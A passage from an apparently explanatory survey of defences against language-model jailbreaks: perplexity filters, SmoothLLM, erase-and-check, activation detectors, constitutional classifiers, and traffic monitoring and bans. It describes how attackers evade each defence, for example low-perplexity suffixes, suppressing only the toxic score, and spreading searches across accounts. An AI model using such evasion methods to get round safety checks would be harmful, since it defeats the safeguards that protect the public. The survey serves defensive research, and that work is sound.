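*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both versions on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The plain filter missed at most 1% of GCG prompts on any model, and the windowed filter missed none. On average, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 9%, with a high of 16% on one model. The researchers thought losing one legitimate request in ten would be unacceptable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to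 another defence, or using the flags to help find malicious users.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked at where the false alarms come from. They used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are long because they add a suffix to a complete request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in their test set, but it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities as low as ordinary text.

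The filter needs very little computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that it may need no extra computation, because a model already computes these probabilities in normal use.

### Why fluent attacks pass

An attacker who knows about the filter can add low perplexity to the search objective. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this with GCG in 2023, and giving more weight to perplexity soon reduced the attack's success rate to that of plain harmful requests. The best variant succeeded on 52% of requests, but only 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter.

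The researchers warned that better search methods might change this, and such methods soon did. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a deliberately simple test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". The filter separated standard GCG prompts from natural ones perfectly, but a redesigned attack produced prompts with much lower perplexity than the natural ones. A one-word target probably makes the attacker's job easier, but later results on harmful requests are similar. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a perplexity threshold of 1,000 cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the rate for a set of more natural suffixes fell only from 76.9% to 76.0%. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on new attacks.

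Policy-based attacks produce low-perplexity text almost automatically. The policy generates text by sampling probable tokens, so another language model will usually give those tokens a high probability too. This explanation fits Google's tests on prompt injections, in which a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

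Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because many real users' prompts are less predictable than those generated by an attacker's model. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) set a threshold for each of four models at the level that would reject 10% of 5,000 real chat prompts. The thresholds ranged from 245 to 536, while the paper's attack prompts averaged between 44 and 105. A filter strict enough to catch the average attack prompt would therefore reject more than 10% of legitimate requests.

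### Paraphrasing

A defender can also try to disrupt the attack without detecting it. In a paraphrasing defence, a second model rewords the prompt before the target model answers, ideally keeping the request and removing the adversarial suffix. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser.

| Model | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing | Plain harmful request |
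|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, but it couldn't make a model safer than it was without the attack. Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without a suffix. It did slightly better with paraphrasing because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase the requests.

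The defence requires one extra generation from another model for every request. It doesn't raise false alarms, but it made answers to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse by the paper's measure. Part of this loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

An attacker with the paraphraser's weights can search for a prompt that makes the paraphraser reproduce the suffix. The researchers confirmed that this is possible for a ten-token string with Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser. It should be harder when the paraphraser is secret. Fluent jailbreaks that work because of their meaning, such as past-tense questions, don't need this search, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning.

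### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took advantage of how fragile GCG suffixes are. Randomly replacing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. Their defence doesn't need to know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. It makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge $J$ then marks each reply as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and the majority is harmful if

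$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big)>\frac{1}{2}$$

where $Q_j$ is the $j$-th altered copy. SmoothLLM returns a random reply from the majority, even when the majority is harmful.

Voting amplifies whatever effect the random changes have. With ten copies, if each has a 20% chance of producing a harmful reply, the majority will be harmful only 0.6% of the time. But if a fluent prompt survives the typos and each copy has a 70% chance, the majority will be harmful 85% of the time. The results fit this pattern. With enough copies, SmoothLLM kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both models, but it only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. (On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29.)

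The model has to generate $N$ replies to every request, and $N$ is typically up to 20. Even $N = 2$ reduces GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs vastly more than $N$ queries to find one suffix, so the attacker does far more work than the defender. That comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because the attacker may be able to reuse a suffix many times, while the provider has to generate extra replies for every user.

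Random typos also make ordinary answers worse. When 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes replacing the typos with changes that preserve meaning.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Gradients can't pass through SmoothLLM's random changes, so they optimised suffixes against a similar system that allows gradients, then tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is fairly weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker could skip gradients and query the defended system directly.

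Zhang and colleagues' paper on Manifold Trajectory Kinetics reports very different results from outside tests of SmoothLLM. In one, SmoothLLM caught 95% of GCG prompts and falsely flagged 6% of ordinary prompts. In another, on Llama 2, its AUROC for GCG was only 0.551. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random jailbreak higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two tests used different harmless prompts, but the gap is so wide that both figures are hard to rely on.

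### What erase-and-check guarantees

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it assumes that changing a certain number of characters always breaks the attack. Attackers can try to find suffixes that still work after that many changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attack works.

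Erase-and-check relies on a separate safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes, it checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker adds a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the erased versions of $P+\alpha$ is $P$ itself, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt. This holds for every such $\alpha$, including suffixes from future attacks. The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of erase-and-check under attack. On requests from AdvBench, the bound was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier.

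The guarantee holds only if the filter recognises the original request, and the attacker leaves that request intact and adds no more than $d$ tokens. PAIR, policy-based attacks and past-tense rephrasing can all rewrite the request, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The 100% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because DistilBERT's training examples of harmful requests came from AdvBench too.

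Covering more kinds of insertion quickly becomes expensive. The table shows the number of checks for a prompt of 40 tokens, including the attacker's.

| Longest attack covered ($d$) | Tokens at the end | One block anywhere | Tokens scattered anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 191 | 760,099 |
| 10 | 11 | 356 | about 1.2 billion |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | about 620 billion |

The procedure needs $d+1$ checks for a suffix of up to $d$ tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered through a prompt of length $n$, it needs $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ checks, because it has to try every set of up to $d$ tokens that the attacker might have added.

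Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat partly erased safe prompts as safe. In their tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter flagged 2%. They also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the erased texts. It took 0.03 seconds per prompt and caught more than 90% of GCG prompts, but it lacks the guarantee.

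### An optimised protective prompt

Robust Prompt Optimization uses the attacker's own technique for defence. It searches for a short string $u$ that the provider can add to every prompt:

$$\min_{u}\;\max_{a\in A}\;-\log p(r\mid x,a,u)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $r$ is a refusal and $A$ is a set of attacks. This is adversarial training, except that it optimises a string of text instead of the model's weights.

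The search is done in advance, so the defence adds only a few tokens to each request. This objective has no term for harmless requests, so a developer would have to test separately for over-refusal. The method's developers reported low attack success rates, but redesigned attacks later defeated it. Any fixed protective text is vulnerable to attackers who can include it in their own search. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* showed this with a different protective system prompt, which stopped almost no attacks once the researchers re-optimised the suffix with the prompt in place.

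### Circuit breakers

A fluently worded prompt can get past a text filter, but a model that gives a harmful answer still has to represent the harmful content internally. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes circuit breakers as a training method that reroutes those representations before they reach the output.

The training compares the model's activations $a_\theta$ with those of a frozen copy of the original model, $a_0$. In simplified form, it minimises

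$$c_1\max\big(0,\cos(a_\theta(x_h),a_0(x_h))\big)+c_2\,\lVert a_\theta(x_b)-a_0(x_b)\rVert$$

where $x_h$ is a text containing harmful content, $x_b$ is a harmless one, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance. The first term is zero once the activations for harmful text no longer point in their original direction. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. If an attack gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the activations needed to continue it are no longer there, and the output tends to break down into nonsense.

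In principle, this method works no matter how the attacker obtained the harmful opening, which addresses the weakness of shallow refusal training. It requires a fine-tuning run but no extra computation per request. A mistake on a harmless request would produce a broken answer rather than a visible false alarm. The method's developers reported strong results, but other researchers later defeated the released models.

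### How JBShield failed

Activation detectors leave the model unchanged and compare its activations with known patterns, as the simple probes in some production systems do. JBShield looks for two patterns, each a direction in the space of activations, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues studied. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield measures how closely a prompt matches each direction and flags it only if

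$$s_{\text{toxic}}\ge T_{\text{toxic}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}}\ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

where $s$ is a similarity score and $T$ a threshold. A second component then adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts to make a safe reply more likely.

JBShield's developers reported that GCG never succeeded on Llama 3 8B, even when they changed its objective to fool the detector. They did not describe that objective in detail, and no code for it was available, so when Derya and Sunar re-examined the claim in May 2026, they designed their own adaptive attack with full access to the model and the detector.

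JBShield flags a prompt only when its toxic score and jailbreak score are both high, so an attacker has to lower just one. The new attack suppresses refusal while reducing the toxic score. In its strongest setting, every prompt had a toxic score below the threshold and a jailbreak score above it, so JBShield flagged none of them. The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the component that adjusts activations. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples per group still left success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

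These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. The 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, from 100 requests. A simpler attack that only lowered the toxic score also had 47 successes, out of 94 candidates, for a rate of 50.0%. By number of successes, the simpler attack did just as well, although Derya and Sunar conclude that a strong attack must also suppress refusal.

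### Representation Trajectory Verification

The successful attacks left an inconsistent trace. Partway through the model, their match with the refusal direction was close to neutral, but by the last layer it had drifted back towards that of harmful prompts. Derya and Sunar built a new detector around this pattern, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the match at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a fingerprint $f(x)$ of 15 numbers. It then calculates the fingerprint's Mahalanobis distance from a set of known prompts:

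$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average fingerprint of the known prompts and $\Sigma$ describes how their fingerprints vary. A small deviation counts heavily if that part of the fingerprint is normally stable. RTV calculates one distance from harmless prompts and another from plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt only if both are large. It therefore lets plain harmful requests through and leaves the model to refuse them.

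With its threshold set to give 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but it flagged 7% of the harmless test prompts. At a stricter 1%, it caught 81% of the attack prompts. RTV adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. It also needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 from each type of attack. But RTV caught fewer prompts from several standard attacks.

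| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Attack redesigned for JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests, at what they describe as 13 times the computation. The search averaged 514.5 steps, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. The ratio therefore measures how much harder RTV is to attack than JBShield, not than an undefended model, and 500 steps is a normal budget for GCG. They also stopped every search at 600 steps, so the ratio could not have gone much above 15 however strong the detector was.

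The published attack may also contain a mistake. One term in its objective is supposed to pull the fingerprint towards those of harmless prompts, but minimising the term as printed would push it away from them. This could be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed formula, a corrected attack might do much better than 7%. Until someone else has attacked RTV on more than one model, that figure is best treated as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

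### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector from Zhang and colleagues in June 2026, compares a prompt's activations at every layer of the model with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 examples by distance from the prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. In a simplified case with five layers, a harmless prompt might produce the ranks 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, and a jailbreak 3, 40, 210, 95, 4, because the jailbreak resembles malicious requests in the middle layers and harmless ones by the end. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags unusual lists of ranks.

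MTK caught 95% of GCG prompts, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful. SelfDefend, which asks GPT-3.5 to judge the prompt, caught 99% but flagged 55% of the harmless lookalikes. MTK's 2% is probably an underestimate, because a quarter of its harmless examples came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and Zhang and colleagues left out any lookalikes that the model refused. They argue that no detector based on the model's activations could be expected to pass those prompts, but users who sent them would still get a refusal.

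The researchers also designed a separate adaptive attack against each of five activation- or gradient-based detectors, including MTK. On Vicuna, MTK caught 85% of the attack prompts and the other four caught none. On Llama 2, MTK caught 76% and the best of the others caught 28%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack both got past MTK and obtained a harmful answer 13% of the time on Vicuna and 17% on Llama 2. They multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of prompts that MTK missed, which assumes that working jailbreaks are no harder to detect than failed ones.

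Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't compute a gradient for them and has to optimise something similar instead. Research on image classifiers has repeatedly found that defences like this can look strong until someone finds a better substitute. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes and acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also found that MTK's AUROC varied from 0.82 to 0.93 depending on which datasets the examples came from.

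MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 examples at every layer, but it was one of the faster detectors the researchers timed. Using only the later half of the layers roughly halves the extra work and still gives good results.

False alarms would be a bigger obstacle for a large service. Suppose a provider receives a million prompts, 100 of which are GCG jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, MTK would catch about 93 of the jailbreaks and flag about 50,000 harmless prompts. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce the flagged harmless prompts to about 1,000, but MTK would then catch only 19 of the jailbreaks.

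## Do classifiers and traffic monitoring stop the search?

A detector that wrongly flags one prompt in twenty is of little use to a large service, so developers have worked on classifiers that make far fewer mistakes. The best published system refuses about one request in 2,000 and has held up well against people who write jailbreaks by hand. Automated search has been more successful. In February 2026, UK government researchers reported getting past two deployed classifier systems for a few hundred dollars each. But their searches took hundreds of thousands of queries, so a provider that monitors its traffic has many chances to notice them.

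### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and decides whether to block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the ones Anthropic developed for its Claude models. These classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. Someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer is much less dangerous.

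The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but blocking one for mustard gas. A model without safety training then writes requests and replies that cover all the rules. Anthropic translates and paraphrases them, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

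The first version used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the reply as Claude wrote it, so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. The second classifier therefore had to judge unfinished text. For a reply of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y\mid o_{1:t})$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the reply and $y$ records whether the complete reply is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The sum trains the classifier to predict, at every token, how the whole reply will turn out.

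### Red-teaming the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten weapons-related questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

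However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was too strict to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude alone and used 23.7% more compute. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. The 4,720 hours therefore apply to the prototype, and the 0.38-point increase applies to the later version. The automated test used prepared prompts instead of a search that could respond to the classifiers.

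A public demo in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded version of Claude. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack in some respects, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic says that in practice it could update the classifiers and investigate users who kept setting them off.

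### The January 2026 version

Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can miss harmful content because neither checks the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could disguise harmful content so that the prompt and the reply each looked harmless on its own. The disguise often made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's capability even less.

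Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses little compute and decides which exchanges the exchange classifier needs to see. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flagged exchange is only sent on to the exchange classifier.

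In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations Claude has already computed. At each token it calculates

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. A higher $z_t$ means the exchange looks more harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't set it off.

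Training such a probe is awkward because the first half of a harmful reply may be perfectly harmless. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, it would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\bar z_k/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3 and $\tau$ is 1, they get about 1%, 5% and 95% of the weight. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless, while a confident false alarm on a harmless reply costs it a great deal.

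The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On a set of past jailbreaks, combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute. This seems to be because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

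Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs after people had attacked each one by hand. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first design |
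|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4.

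The newer design clearly saves compute, but it is less clear that it is more robust. At the first design's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The red-teaming rules and some of the questions also changed between tests. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In the 2026 comparison, however, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third.

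According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Hours of manual red-teaming are therefore a poor guide to how long a defence will last against an automated attack.

### What automated attacks achieved

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a layered pipeline they built from open models, with classifiers before and after Qwen3-14B. The pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, already more than most services could accept. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the strongest of three standard attacks never succeeded, but an attack they designed for layered pipelines succeeded on 71%. When they developed that attack on a substitute pipeline, without querying the real one, it still succeeded on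 33%.

The best evidence on commercial systems comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute ran an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack relied only on whether the system blocked each query. It got past both classifiers and worked on harmful questions that had not been used to develop it.

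| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's prompt classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on unseen questions | 25.5% (68% with better prompting) | 75.6% |

The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contained. Before the attack, the score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%.

These figures leave out much of what the attack required. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute says its target was the system that had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. That figure matches the 2025 demo, so the result is not clear evidence about the January 2026 version. Most importantly, the institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary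 accounts banned.

The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack and recommends adding batch-level monitoring. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent or less, so price is hardly an obstacle, but sending 660,000 queries without leaving a trace is difficult.

Other tests show that strong safeguards are still far from universal. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a member of the institute's team, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. Getting one model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, but getting it to give other kinds of harmful help took only ten minutes. Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In *Introducing the AI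 Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each to break, but the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

### Hidden scores, query limits and bans

An attacker can improve prompts through search only by learning which ones came closer to working, so a provider can try to withhold that information. The simplest measure is to hide the classifier's score and report only whether it blocked the request. A score shows the attacker every small improvement, whereas a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Hiding the score slows the search, but the institute's attack succeeded using only yes-or-no answers.

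Hiding the model's replies may achieve even less against an attacker who writes fluent prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues gave a PAIR-style attacker ten tries at each of 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded on 72 when it could read the replies and on 70 when it learned only that it had failed. With a defence applied to both the prompt and the reply, the figures were 48 and 41. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the attacker's advantage came from more tries, which suggests that limiting attempts matters more than making refusals less informative.

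Query limits slow a search even when it goes undetected. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the institute's 660,000 queries would take one account nearly two years. But 660 accounts could send them in a day, so a cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

Bans make use of the classifier's flags as well. A simple example shows how different an ordinary user and a search would look. It rests on these assumptions:

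- An ordinary user sends 50 messages a day, or 1,500 in a month, and the classifier flags 0.05% of them, the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system.
- A biochemist sends as many messages, but the classifier flags 1% of them because of their subject.
- A search sends 660,000 queries, and the classifier flags half of them. (The institute did not report the true share in its announcement.)
- Flags are independent, and the provider bans an account after ten flags in a month.

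| | Queries | Expected flags | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1,500 | 0.75 | Chance of a ban below one in 100 million |
| Biochemist | 1,500 | 15 | Chance of a ban about 93% |
| Search on one account | 660,000 | 330,000 | Ban after about 20 queries |

The search would need about 33,000 accounts. If each cost a dollar to set up, the attack would cost around $33,000 instead of $330. An attacker who kept the flagged share to 1% would need only 660 accounts, so the defence's benefit depends heavily on what share of queries the classifier flags.

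The example also shows why automatic bans are risky. Real flags aren't independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly, so a rule that never affects most users could ban nearly every biochemist. A provider could review accounts before banning them, or verify which users are specialists.

A patient attacker could also spread the search across 330,000 accounts, so that each got only one flag. If the provider had a million ordinary users, about 354,000 of them would get exactly one flag in a month anyway. The provider might notice that the number of accounts with one flag had nearly doubled, but it couldn't tell from flag counts which ones belonged to the attacker. It would have to compare the prompts sent from different accounts.

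### Linking related requests

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that makes this comparison as requests arrive. They designed it for cyberattacks in which the attacker splits a harmful task among many accounts so that each account's work looks ordinary. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

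Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. It then turns the request into an embedding $e$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers, and finds the closest existing group:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,\langle e,c_j\rangle$$

where $c_j$ is the average embedding of group $j$, and $\langle e,c_j\rangle$ measures similarity. The request joins that group if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. When a request looks suspicious, or a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from different conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation.

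In simulated traffic, the monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Brown and colleagues also let people who fully knew how it worked attack it for two months. Somewhat to their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large commercial service would have far more.

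In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested the same design against automated jailbreak searches in November 2026. They used 35 harmful requests, and their monitor checked each group of similar queries once it contained five. The table shows how often each search got a harmful request past the defence.

| Search | Classifier that reads one query at a time | With related queries linked | Search redesigned for the linked defence |
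|---|---|---|---|
| The UK institute's attack | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

Linking queries worked extremely well against attackers who didn't expect it, but almost not at all once they did. For one of the redesigned attacks, the 97% and 100% figures assume that the attacker knew the monitor's settings, the worst case for the defender. That attack still succeeded on at least 89% of requests when the attacker wrongly guessed which model the monitor used to compare queries, and on 94% against a second, more elaborate monitor.

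Linking also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%, which would mean about 52 refusals a month for the ordinary user in the earlier example, up from five. An attacker could deliberately raise that share further. Sabolić and colleagues added another 5.2 percentage points with only 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic. A provider would probably do better to treat linked requests as a reason to investigate than to block every later request that resembles them.

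This is a fairly harsh test of the idea. Sabolić and colleagues gave the monitor no account information and banned no one, so the institute's attack could send up to 250,000 queries per request. They also used prompted general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the job, and they counted a query as successful if it got past the defence, regardless of how the model would have replied. The search might be much harder for an attacker who had to avoid bans and keep their queries from being linked. Both studies used simulated services, and neither measured how much query limits or bans slow a search on a live one.

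### Retraining on new attacks

A provider can also change the classifier while the search is running, or soon after it succeeds. A prompt that took 660,000 queries to find is much less useful if it stops working a week later.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), a provider that sees a new jailbreak has a language model write many variations of it, then uses them to update its defences. More variations generally gave better protection. Fine-tuning a guard model on the variations worked best and benefited most from adding more. The provider can learn from a handful of examples, which is useful because a new attack may appear only a few times before it causes harm.

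Regular retraining also helps when jailbreaks change more slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained once got worse as people's jailbreaks evolved, but retraining it regularly on its own labels for new traffic let it keep up without more human labelling. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones and learn from them. An automated search can change its prompts much faster and looks for ones the detector labels as harmless. A detector retrained on its own labels could then learn to treat those jailbreaks as harmless, so the provider would need another source of labels, such as people reviewing suspicious accounts.

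A provider has to know about an attack before it can retrain against it. The UK institute told both companies about its attack before publication, and they each developed specific countermeasures. A criminal would keep the prompt secret, so the provider would have to find it in its own traffic.

### What is lost when the weights are public

All these measures depend on the attacker having to go through the provider. A November 2026 study by Bayoumi and colleagues of a layered defence for open-weight models helps show how much protection is lost when the attacker doesn't have to.

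Their defence marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The model then reads its reply in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful. An earlier design applied the extra protection only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system could fail in the same way if its probe missed an attack, so the probe needs a low threshold for flagging.

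The researchers tested the defence with a fixed prompt for each request, then with a PAIR-style attacker that had ten tries. They also measured refusals of the harmless XSTest requests.

| Model | Defence | Attack success, fixed prompt | Attack success, ten tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
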